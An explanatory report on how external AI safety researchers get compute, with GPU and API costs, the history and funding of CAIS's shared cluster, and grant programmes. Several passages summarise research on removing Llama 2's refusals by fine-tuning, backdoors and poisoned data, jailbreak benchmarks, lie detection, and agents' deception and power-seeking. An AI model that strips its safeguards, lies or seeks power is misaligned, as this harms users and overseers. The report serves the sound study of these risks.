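# Compute provided to AI safety researchers by philanthropies, nonprofits, safety institutes and AI developers

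## What safety researchers use compute for and how it reaches them

Compute is processing power for training or running AI models. People buy chips, rent them by the hour, or pay a company to run a model for them. AI safety research, the study of how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, depends on compute because many of its experiments consist of running a model thousands of times, or changing a model and measuring the effect. Researchers at the large AI companies use their employers' machines. External safety researchers, who work at universities, at nonprofits or independently, have to find compute elsewhere. Several philanthropies, nonprofits, government institutes and AI developers now give them compute or pay for it.

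### Chips, hours and tokens

Most AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first built to draw images. Drawing images takes many simple calculations at once, and neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs used in AI research. Its A100 came out in 2020, followed by the H100 and H200, and then the faster B200 and B300. Memory matters as much as speed because a model has to fit into it. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes and a B200 about 180.

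A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so eight GPUs running for a day make 192 GPU-hours. A cluster is a set of GPUs with fast connections between them, which lets one job use many of them at once.

Researchers can run some experiments without their own chips by using an API (application programming interface), which lets their program send text over the internet to a model on the developer's machines and receive a reply. The developer charges by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for the Claude models, estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000.

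### Querying a company's model

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model hides a mistake from its user. The researcher writes 1,000 scenarios and runs each one ten times, because a model's answers vary. If every conversation takes 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the experiment uses 30 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. The cost depends mostly on the model. The table uses Anthropic's prices at the start of December 2026 and those in OpenAI's *Pricing* as of September.

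| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of 10,000 conversations | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $8 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $18 | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $160 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $320 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $640 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $800 | OpenAI |

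Usually a second model grades the transcripts. If Sonnet 5.5 reads 4,000 tokens and writes 200 for each conversation, grading adds $100. The whole experiment on Opus 5.5 then costs $420 at the standard rate. Both companies charge half as much for batches of queries whose answers can wait, which brings the total down to $210. A model that reasons at length before answering will cost more, because the developer bills the reasoning as output.

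Tests of agents, models that work through a long task step by step, cost more because the model has to process everything that has happened so far at each step. In a task of 50 steps where each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 of them written by the model, one run consumes about 2.55 million input tokens. On Opus 5.5 that run costs $10.70, and a thousand runs cost $10,700. Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price to store text between steps, but only 5% of the normal price to read it back. Switching on this caching cuts the cost of the thousand runs to about $1,490, but a researcher who doesn't know about the setting could spend a small grant on one experiment.

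### Looking inside an open-weight model

Researchers who study what happens inside a model use open-weight models, because an API returns little besides text. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers learned during training. A researcher might record the model's internal signals while it answers questions, then train a small classifier to detect lies from those signals. This work requires a GPU with the whole model loaded.

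Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, has 27 billion parameters. Each parameter normally takes two bytes, so the model fills 54 gigabytes and fits on one H100. A project that uses the chip 40 hours a week for six weeks needs 240 GPU-hours. Lambda, a GPU rental company, lists a single H100 at $4.29 an hour in its October 2026 price list, *AI cloud pricing*, so the project would cost about $1,030. Leaving the machine on at night and over weekends would raise the bill to about $4,320.

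A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has 397 billion parameters and needs 794 gigabytes of memory. Four B200s hold only 720 gigabytes, so the researcher has to rent a machine with eight. At $6.69 per GPU-hour, the same 240 hours cost about $12,800. Rounding each parameter to one byte would let the model fit on four B200s, with some loss of accuracy.

Rental prices vary considerably. The table compares Lambda's rates with on-demand rates from Nebius, another rental company (*AI Cloud pricing*), and with market-wide estimates from EconoTimes (*B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

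| Chip | Lambda, October 2026 | Nebius, November 2026 | EconoTimes, 28 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | $2.79 | – | – |
| H100 | $3.29–4.29 | $4.50 | $2.95 |
| H200 | – | $5.40 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $6.69–6.99 | $8.50 | $9.52 |
| B300 | – | $9.50 | $10.85 |

List prices overstate what many customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a survey for the GPU marketplace Akash, found far higher list prices at the big general-purpose clouds, with $6.88 an hour at Amazon, about $11.06 at Google and up to $12.29 at Microsoft. The amount of compute a gift of cloud credits buys therefore depends heavily on the provider. For example, $10,000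 rents about 2,300 H100-hours at Lambda's single-chip rate and about 900 at Google's list price.

Clusters cost more per chip and come in larger units. Lambda rents its linked H100s at $6.16 per GPU-hour in blocks of at least 16 for at least two weeks, so the smallest order is about $33,000. Nebius sells H100 time from $0.79 an hour to customers who accept that it may take the machine back at short notice. That can suit a job that saves its progress often, but it is awkward for exploring a model interactively.

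GPU prices rose through 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity sold out. Nebius raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The price of Anthropic's top model fell from $10 and $50 per million tokens for the previous version to $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

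### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. Safety researchers use it to create models to study, such as one with a hidden goal that other researchers then try to detect, and to test how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. With support from the Center for AI Safety, Pranav Gade and three colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 so that it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

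Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which reduces the hardware needed and therefore the cost (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses only LoRA and charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists its rates from 17 July 2026. At those rates, training the small model Qwen3-8B on 50 million tokens, roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examples seen a few times each, costs $22. The same amount of training on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B costs $330.

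An experiment usually needs more than one run, though. A researcher who compares five versions of a dataset under four training settings, and repeats each combination three times to rule out chance, needs 60 runs. Those cost $1,320 on the small model and $19,800 on the large one, before any testing of the results. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and learns from their scores, costs even more because Tinker also bills for the text of the attempts. The July price change raised the rate for that text by about half in most cases.

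Renting a GPU can be cheaper. Huynh estimated that the $22 run would cost $4.55 on a rented A100, assuming working training code and a GPU that is never idle. Huynh's employer, Beam, rents out GPUs and competes with Tinker. According to the same article, Tinker is usually cheaper when a rented GPU would be busy less than 40 to 50% of the time, which is the case for much exploratory research.

Nearly all of this applies to open-weight models. OpenAI used to sell fine-tuning of its own models to anyone, but by September 2026 it had closed the platform to new users.

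### Who goes without

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, argues that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, and that many researchers outside industry can't do advanced work because large models are expensive and cumbersome to run. CAIS gives no figures for this, and it runs its own compute programme. The sample budgets only partly support its argument. Most funded university groups can afford a few hundred dollars of API queries or a month and a half on one H100. Running large numbers of agents, using the biggest open-weight models or doing anything that needs a cluster costs ten thousand dollars or more, and pilot studies and failed runs add to the cost of a real project.

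The shortage affects researchers differently depending on where they work. University groups can often use a campus cluster, but they share it with other departments and may have to wait for older chips. Small nonprofits seldom own hardware, and the money they spend renting it comes from the same budget as salaries. Independent researchers have the fewest options because they have no institution to sign a cloud contract or support an application.

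Ordinary research grants are of limited help in getting compute. They pay mainly for people, and many fields need only a laptop and a modest computing budget, so applicants and reviewers aren't used to large sums for GPU time. Applicants also set their budgets long before the work begins, and prices can rise in the meantime. The contract price of H100s, for example, rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Many American universities charge overhead on rented computing but not on equipment above a certain price, which pushes researchers towards buying. But a server with eight H100s costs about $250,000 to $320,000 by Narahari's figures, which is more than many entire grants.

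### The forms in which help comes

The most direct form of support is time on a shared cluster. The provider owns or leases the GPUs, and researchers submit jobs to them for free. The best-known example in AI safety is the CAIS cluster, which has 256 A100s and its own support staff. Cloud credits are a prepaid balance that researchers can use to rent any of the machines one cloud company offers. API credits are a prepaid balance for querying a developer's models. They cost the developer less than their face value if its list prices include a margin, but researchers can't use them to study a model's internals. Fine-tuning credits pay for training on a service such as Tinker, which gives every new user $150, enough for six of the $22 runs.

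Cash is the most flexible form of support, provided the funder lets the recipient spend it on compute. Some researchers instead get compute from a fellowship or an employer, along with a stipend, a desk or a supervisor, and normally lose access when the fellowship or job ends.

One programme may combine several of these. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, an international fund that began in 2025, made grants of £50,000 to £1 million that year and can add cloud credits, API credits and advice from the institute's researchers. The institute says the credits allow experiments "beyond typical academic reach".

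Programmes differ in who may apply, who decides, how much they give, what conditions they attach and what results they produce. One example from outside AI safety is Stanford HAI's *Google Cloud Credit Grants*, which Google funds and the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence awards. Any Stanford researcher may apply, though students need a faculty member's endorsement, and nobody outside the university is eligible. Awards go up to $100,000. Applicants write one paragraph to request $5,000 or less and two pages to request the largest amounts. The institute judges how well a project fits its interests, how exciting it is, whether it brings disciplines together and whether it really needs the cloud, but does not attempt a detailed technical review. It warns that demand has greatly increased and that it may not meet requests in full.

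The credits expire after a year and can't be extended, so a student who falls ill or a team whose code is late loses any unused credits. At the end, recipients report their results, the credits they used and any publications. These reports can show what people did with the compute, but not whether they would have found another way to do the same work.

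## The Center for AI Safety's shared cluster

CAIS launched its cluster in February 2023, according to its year-end newsletter (Center for AI Safety, 2023). The organisation was then ten months old. In 2022 it had five employees and spent $816,760, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile based on tax filings, and its main activities were a workshop, a competition and a fellowship for philosophers. The cluster was a far bigger commitment, with 256 80-gigabyte A100s that researchers could use free for work on the safety of machine learning.

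The cluster's machines exchanged data at 1,600 gigabits per second, according to the Center for AI Safety's application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. This speed matters when a model is too big for one machine, because the GPUs then have to exchange intermediate results between machines at every step. A link of that speed can move the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model in under a second, compared with almost two minutes for an ordinary 10-gigabit connection.

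CAIS rents this hardware from Oracle's cloud business, according to *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024), a case study by WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software. Steven Basart, who led research and development at CAIS, told WEKA that safety work had become "very cost prohibitive" and that pooling money in one cluster made more sense than having each researcher spend millions. Renting lets CAIS resize the cluster without buying or selling chips.

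### Using the cluster

According to the Center for AI Safety's user guide, *Getting Started*, the head of a research group contacts an administrator, who approves the request and issues a username. The researcher then connects remotely to a login node, a shared machine meant only for preparing work. To get a GPU, they send a request to Slurm, a widely used program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines as they become free. A user can ask for one GPU and work on it interactively, or submit a job that needs many and come back when it has finished.

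Basart explained that each reinforcement learning simulation may need only one GPU, but a researcher wants to run many simulations at once. Studies of large language models may need several GPUs for a single copy of the model. Slurm can schedule both kinds of job on the same hardware, which is one advantage of a shared cluster over separately rented machines.

CAIS also has staff who help users, and the storage problems described by WEKA give some idea of their work. A training job may read millions of small files, and the storage system has to look up the location of each one. On the cluster's original system, these lookups were slow enough to delay jobs. Users also kept separate copies of the same datasets, and one person unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of synthetic data during a training run. CAIS moved the files onto drives inside the GPU machines, where 70% of the space had been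 unused, and gave each user a quota. Storage costs fell by 90%, according to Basart, and CAIS estimated that storage became five times as fast. Both figures come from WEKA's marketing material, which features CAIS as a customer. But the problems are common, and a small group that rents its own GPUs has to solve them without help.

### What it cost and who paid

CAIS spent $2.8 million on the cluster in 2023, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which reproduces the programme descriptions in CAIS's tax filing. This was more than three times the whole organisation's spending in 2022. If all 256 GPUs ran from the start of February, they provided about 2.05 million GPU-hours at $1.36 each. The hourly cost would be higher if Oracle delivered the GPUs in stages. Lambda was charging $2.79 an hour for an A100 in October 2026, so CAIS seems to have got a good price.

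No grant in the public records lists the cluster as its purpose, so CAIS evidently paid for it out of general funds. The largest identifiable source of those funds was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, three months before the launch. Another $4.03 million followed in April 2023, according to *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) from Good Ventures, the foundation that paid both grants.

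Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a list compiled from tax filings, shows $13.0 million from nine funders in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave the most, followed by the Silicon Valley Community Foundation with $2.5 million. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 for safety research, and Manifold for Charity gave $190,000 for a project on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models.

CAIS also received money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that FTX had given CAIS $6.5 million that year and that FTX's bankruptcy managers were considering whether they could recover it. CAIS's entire revenue for 2022 was $6.66 million, too little to include both this gift and Open Philanthropy's first grant. Grantable lists the Open Philanthropy money under 2023, so the FTX gift may have made up nearly all of CAIS's income in its first year.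 If so, CAIS ran the new cluster for at least some months knowing that it might have to repay more than twice the cluster's annual cost.

Open Philanthropy's support ended soon afterwards. Its *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) announced a final grant of $1.87 million, meant to cover about one year of operations. The cluster alone had cost one and a half times that amount in 2023.

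### From 256 GPUs to 80

By late November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's web page for the project, *CAIS Compute Cluster*, listed 80 A100 GPUs. An outdated figure of 256 GPUs still circulates, including on CAIS's own application form. The web page doesn't say when or why the number fell.

The reduction probably happened in 2024. The web page lists about 100 papers and more than 2,500 citations for the cluster, but at the end of 2024 the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported 109 papers and over 4,000 citations. CAIS must therefore have written the page's totals before then. If it changed the number of GPUs in the same edit, the cluster had already shrunk. WEKA's case study from April 2024 mentions a storage speed measured on "an initial 10-node cluster". Oracle's A100 machines have eight GPUs each, so ten of them hold exactly 80. But WEKA may have tested only part of a larger cluster.

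The timing fits a shortage of money, since Open Philanthropy's last grant was due to run out around October 2024. At the 2023 rate of $1.36 per GPU-hour, 256 GPUs cost about $3.05 million a year and 80 cost about $950,000. But no public document connects the end of the grant with the smaller cluster. A rental contract may have expired, or CAIS may have decided to spend more on its other work.

### Who could get in

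CAIS described the application as "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited, but it let others apply. Students and research assistants got access through the head of their group. The project page lists 16 collaborators, all professors. Twelve worked at American universities and the others at Cambridge, ETH Zurich, Tübingen and KAIST in Korea. Nine were assistant professors, who are usually still building up their labs and equipment.

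This arrangement favoured researchers who already had university backing over independent researchers, though some people outside universities did get access. Jeffrey Ladish, one of Gade's co-authors on the Llama 2 study, runs the nonprofit Palisade Research.

CAIS later restricted new outside access to researchers with a safety grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. By May 2026 it had stopped accepting new outside applications, and it had not resumed by 25 November. *CAIS Field Building*, its overview of its projects, still listed the cluster in November as an active project with free access for researchers. Existing users presumably keep their accounts, but newcomers who find the overview first could easily think they can still apply.

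On the application form, CAIS asked for projects in "ML safety" without defining the term. The 56 papers on the project page suggest that it interpreted the term broadly. At least eight are about backdoors or poisoned training data, meaning hidden flaws planted in a model during training. Five come from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, which studies how models represent facts and concepts internally. Others deal with privacy, deception, or making models forget dangerous knowledge.

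Several papers have a looser connection to AI safety. Two use machine learning to find malware on Android phones and security flaws in code. *WebArena* built realistic websites for testing AI agents, and *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* made models better at representing text. Work like this can be useful to safety researchers, but a funder with a narrow definition of safety would probably have turned some of it down.

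### What a share of the cluster can run

Running day and night, 256 GPUs provide about 2.24 million GPU-hours a year. With 80 GPUs the total is about 700,000, which would cost nearly $2 million at Lambda's price for A100s. CAIS lists more than 150 active researchers. If 150 researchers shared 80 GPUs equally, each would get just over half a GPU, or about 4,670 GPU-hours a year, worth about $13,000.

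Slurm assigns whole GPUs to whoever is next in the queue, and most users are not running anything most of the time. According to WEKA, about 30 researchers were using the cluster at a time before CAIS changed its storage system. If 30 people shared 80 GPUs equally, each would have two or three. Sharing works less well just before a conference deadline, when many groups want to run their last experiments in the same week.

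This share is enough for a lot of research on small and mid-sized models. Qwen3.6-27B fits on one A100, as it does on one H100, and a six-week project of 240 GPU-hours would use 5% of one researcher's yearly share. The share also covers many small fine-tuning runs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training Qwen3-8B on 50 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, and good code reaches perhaps 40% of that, so the run takes a little over five hours. Sixty such runs take about 320 GPU-hours, less than one month's share.

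Bigger models need many GPUs at once. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B fills 794 gigabytes, and a machine with eight A100s has only 640, so it takes two machines. Those 16 GPUs are a fifth of the cluster, and using them would use up one researcher's share for the year in 12 days. Ordinary fine-tuning needs more memory, because the GPUs have to hold several extra numbers for each parameter while adjusting it. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 gigabytes, which also takes two machines. When the cluster had 256 GPUs, a 16-GPU job took up only 6% of it.

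An individual user cannot feasibly train a language model from scratch. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, about the scale of the smallest Llama 2 model from 2023, takes around 187,000 GPU-hours on A100s. Training it would occupy all 80 GPUs for more than three months, whereas the original cluster could have finished in one month.

The A100 is also slower than newer chips. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format that researchers normally use for training, and a B200 about 2,250 trillion. By that measure, CAIS's 80 A100s equal about 25 H100s or 11 B200s. The gap is smaller when a model generates text for one user at a time, because speed then depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory. An H100 reads its memory about 1.7 times as fast as an A100, and a B200 about four times as fast.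 At Lambda's prices, a dollar buys two to three times as much peak arithmetic on the newer chips as on an A100. Renting A100s still makes sense for someone with an unusually cheap contract, or for experiments on models too small to make full use of a larger chip.

Some universities have expanded their own clusters in the meantime. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, opened a cluster of 144 A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory each in spring 2023, when CAIS had more GPUs with twice as much memory each. The institute then added 384 H100s, and in March 2026 it announced 424 H200s and 192 chips of a newer type. It now has 1,144 GPUs, according to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster*, or 14 times as many as CAIS. A researcher at Harvard may have little need for CAIS's machines today, but even one A100 with technical support can be useful to researchers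 at universities without such a cluster.

### Papers and citations

CAIS has published several sets of figures about the cluster's users and output.

| Period | GPUs | Researchers | Papers | Citations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To November 2023 | – | about 200 signed up | 32 | – | Center for AI Safety |
| 2023 | 256 | over 200 served | 36, some under review | – | Impala |
| To the end of 2024 | – | about 350 supported | 109 | over 4,000 | Center for AI Safety |
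| Web page, November 2026 | 80 | over 150 active | about 100 | over 2,500 | Center for AI Safety |

The numbers of researchers differ partly because CAIS has counted both everyone who has ever used the cluster and only its active users. About 350 people had used it by the end of 2024, while the 150 on the web page are active users. WEKA's claim that the number of researchers grew from 30 to over 200 with its software may compare the same two kinds of count. Thirty was the average number working at one time, but the figure of over 200 looks like a count of accounts, since CAIS had signed up about 200 people in total by November 2023.

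The lower citation figure is almost certainly older, because the same papers cannot have had over 4,000 citations in 2024 and only 2,500 two years later. The most recent dated totals are therefore from the end of 2024, and the public figures do not show how much research the smaller cluster has supported since.

The paper counts are also approximate. CAIS's 2023 newsletter gives a total of 32 but accounts for only 27, three by name and "24 more". The totals also include CAIS's own research. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is an author of eight of the 56 papers on the project page. Dividing the $2.8 million spent in 2023 by that year's 36 papers gives about $78,000 per paper, but the actual cost was probably lower because some of that year's computing must have gone into the 77 papers that CAIS added to its count in 2024.

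In CAIS's 2023 user survey, 70% of responding laboratories said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster.

### Five of the papers

Alexander Pan and nine colleagues built MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents behave unethically when they pursue a goal. It uses 134 text adventure games in which the player repeatedly chooses what to do next. The researchers used a language model to label the scenes, then scored each agent on 13 measures of conduct, including deception and power-seeking. Agents trained only to earn points tended to behave worse on these measures. Steering agents towards less harmful choices often reduced the points they earned, but some agents both behaved better and earned more points than a simpler agent. The machine-learning conference ICML selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2023. The games are fiction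 with fixed options, so an agent's conduct in them is only indirect evidence of what it would do with real tools.

Another group, led by Andy Zou, tried to find concepts such as honesty inside a model. In *Representation Engineering*, they gave the model pairs of prompts that differed in the concept, for example by telling it to answer honestly or dishonestly, and recorded its internal signals. The difference between the two sets gave them a direction for the concept. They could measure where a new answer fell along it, or push the signals along it as the model wrote to make the answer more or less honest. The same approach worked for other traits, such as how much a model favoured gaining power. An API would not have been enough for this experiment, because the group had to read and change the model's internal signals.

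Lukas Berglund and six colleagues trained models on sentences linking the names of invented people to descriptions, such as the composer of a particular piece of music. The models could complete a sentence in the order they had seen, but when given the description and asked for the name, they did no better than chance. The researchers called this the reversal curse and found the same pattern with real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The models had no such trouble when the original sentence was in the prompt. The cluster can have provided only some of the study's compute, because the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 as well as an open-weight Llama model, and GPT-3 ran only on machines that OpenAI controlled.

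Lorenzo Pacchiardi and seven colleagues built a lie detector that needs no access to a model's internals. After a suspected lie, it asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a simple statistical classifier uses the answers to predict whether the model lied. The researchers trained the classifier on lies that GPT-3.5 gave when instructed to answer factual questions falsely. The detector also worked on other models, including some that they had fine-tuned to lie, and on lies in new settings such as a sales conversation. In these tests the researchers knew when a model was lying because they had set up the lie. It is harder to check whether the detector would catch lies that nobody set up.

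HarmBench, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, is a standard test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Earlier studies used different requests and scoring, so their results were hard to compare. The researchers tested 33 models and defences against 18 automated methods of getting around refusals. A full comparison therefore covers hundreds of combinations and requires a great many model responses. They also developed a training method that made a model more resistant than earlier defences did. According to the Center for AI Safety, the American and British AI safety institutes used HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

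## Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving: research grants that cover compute

For a time, new users could get access to the CAIS cluster only if they had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. This nonprofit, founded in 2024 by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gives researchers money and arranges compute for them. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, spends far more on AI safety and gives mostly cash. Grantees can spend the money on compute if they include compute in their budgets.

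### Schmidt Sciences' first two rounds

The first round gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The researchers also received computing from CAIS and API access to OpenAI's models, but Schmidt Sciences did not give a dollar value for either. It argued that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute effectively.

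The projects focused on testing language models and needed different kinds of compute. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) describes two at the University of Illinois. Daniel Kang planned to measure how well AI agents carry out complex cyberattacks, which usually means paying for long agent runs. Bo Li planned a virtual environment for attacking and evaluating models, partly to find out how much access to a model an evaluator needs.

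A third project, by Zico Kolter, was about attacks that are developed on one model and also work on another, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Researchers often develop such attacks on an open-weight model, where they can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the answer, and then try them on closed models through an API, so a project like this can use both a cluster and API access. Kolter is also on OpenAI's board, so one recipient of OpenAI's help had a part in governing the company.

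The second call, Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), opened in March. It covered models that reason at length before they answer, and so use a lot of compute when answering as well as during training. Researchers had until 30 April to submit up to 500 words on the most critical safety problem or opportunity created by these models and how they would tackle it. Schmidt Sciences then invited some of them to send a full proposal with a detailed budget. Its criteria included novelty, the applicant's track record, and how likely the work was to make a real difference to safety. Projects could cost up to $500,000 and last 12 to 18 months. Grantees again got CAIS computing and OpenAI credits.

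Schmidt Sciences' web page for the programme, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, lists 20 projects from this round. Even if each received the maximum, the round cost no more than $10 million, the same as the first.

For most grantees, the CAIS compute was probably a modest addition to their grants. An equal share of the cluster was worth about $13,000 a year, or 3.5% of the average first-round award, though heavy users could get more.

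### The 2026 call: money or machines

The next call opened on 18 February 2026, according to the grant-listing site Granted, and closed on 17 May. By then Schmidt Sciences had renamed the programme from AI Safety Science to Science of Trustworthy AI and increased the size of the awards. It offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in the other, for one to three years. An award of $5 million would equal half of the first round's total funding.

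A project's funding tier limits how much compute it can rent. At the March 2026 price for a one-year contract, $2.35 per GPU-hour, eight H100s cost about $165,000 a year and 64 cost about $1.3 million. A lower-tier project could rent eight and still pay several people, but only an upper-tier project could afford 64.

Applicants could request either money for compute or time on Schmidt Sciences' own computing resources. The foundation described these as cutting-edge GPUs and CPUs with large-scale storage and fast networking, but didn't say how many chips it had. Access was "subject to availability and terms". The call doesn't mention CAIS, which by May had stopped taking new outside users. Schmidt Sciences seems to have replaced the borrowed cluster with capacity it controls.

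The call also offered API credits from several leading developers, whereas the earlier rounds had named only OpenAI. It included help from software engineers through the foundation's Virtual Institute for Scientific Software. Engineers can save a project a lot of compute, for example by switching on caching for agent runs.

According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), previous recipients have spent their grants on students, postdocs, conferences, software engineering, cloud GPUs and storage. Grantees may also buy large equipment, which then belongs to their institution. A server with eight H100s would fit within the budget of a lower-tier award.

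Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs, the overhead that a university adds for buildings and administration, at 10% of the award. If a university normally adds 60% to the cost of cloud computing, a researcher who wants $100,000 of GPU time needs $160,000 from a grant without a cap, but about $111,000 from Schmidt Sciences.

The foundation pays for a multi-year project through a series of one-year gifts, and renews them only if the annual report shows enough progress. It can pay several years in advance where the law or a university's rules require this for hiring a postdoc or another critical scientist. A lab that signs a three-year GPU contract to get a lower price risks not receiving the second gift, but yearly gifts let both sides adjust the budget when GPU prices change.

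Researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in any country could apply. Companies could join a project but not lead one. The organisation receiving the money needed American charitable status or its equivalent by the final stage of selection, so someone working alone would have needed an eligible organisation to receive the award. Schmidt Sciences pays to check whether foreign institutions have equivalent status, which can take up to 90 days.

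The foundation's staff and outside reviewers assessed both tiers on the same criteria, with a higher bar for the larger awards:

- fit with the foundation's research agenda
- scientific rigour
- likely effect on the risks from advanced AI
- feasibility within the budget and time
- the team's expertise and time commitment
- cost-effectiveness

The criteria did not separately test whether a project needed its compute, so a large GPU budget had to be justified under the last one. Schmidt Sciences preferred collaborations between several labs and expected to support some shared compute. It warned against proposing a new benchmark without a good argument that the benchmark measures what it should, and against plans to "explore" a subject without naming concrete experiments.

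Decisions on the 2026 call were due that summer, but on 20 September the programme's web page still listed only the 47 projects from the first two rounds.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set out to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months, and more if enough good applications came in. Typical grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants could ask for any of these:

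- research expenses alone, such as API queries, cloud computing and data from human participants
- a single project of six months to two years, including salaries
- a start-up package for a new academic lab
- general support for an existing research organisation
- money to found a new organisation or team

The first option is unusual among research grants because an applicant can get money for compute without building a project budget around it. Open Philanthropy expected to decide some of these requests faster than the rest. It also encouraged graduate students to apply, giving the example of a student who needs more compute for a more ambitious project. The typical minimum of $50,000 rents about 11,700 H100-hours at Lambda's October 2026 rate for a single chip, which is enough to run one chip continuously for 16 months.

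Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and could send several for different projects. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. If it was interested, it asked for a research plan, a timeline and a budget, preferably within six weeks. A short video call usually completed the process for a small grant, while larger grants needed more discussion. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. An applicant who took the full six weeks could expect a decision about four months after the expression of interest, before legal checks and payment.

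The call listed 21 research areas, from studies of deceptive behaviour, which can often be done through an API, to work on monitoring a model's internal signals, which needs GPUs. The most expensive area was probably the design of new, more transparent kinds of language model. Open Philanthropy wanted proposals in this area to aim for a model at least as good as Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the same arithmetic as before, training it once takes about 48,000 A100-hours, or $134,000 at Lambda's rate. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for this area and encouraged applicants to choose others.

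Open Philanthropy limited indirect costs to 10% of direct costs, which was slightly stricter than Schmidt Sciences' limit of 10% of the whole award. If a university waived overhead on donations, Open Philanthropy was willing to make the grant as a gift to meet the limit.

The call closed on 15 April 2025, but the application form stayed open until 15 July for applicants the foundation had asked to revise their first submission and for late applicants, who had to meet a higher standard. The foundation kept considering full proposals into September.

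The call's final payout is harder to establish. Coefficient's technical safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description by the research training programme MATS of a placement with the team for its fellows. That is nearly four times the planned $40 million, but the total probably includes many grants unrelated to the call, because the team also seeks out projects and helps to found organisations.

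### Coefficient's spending since the call

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by about the start of September it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals include security work and fieldbuilding, such as training people for careers in AI safety, so they overstate what researchers received for experiments.

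Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for compute and higher salaries. Its staff encouraged Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, to expand, and Redwood is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new organisation, Resolution.

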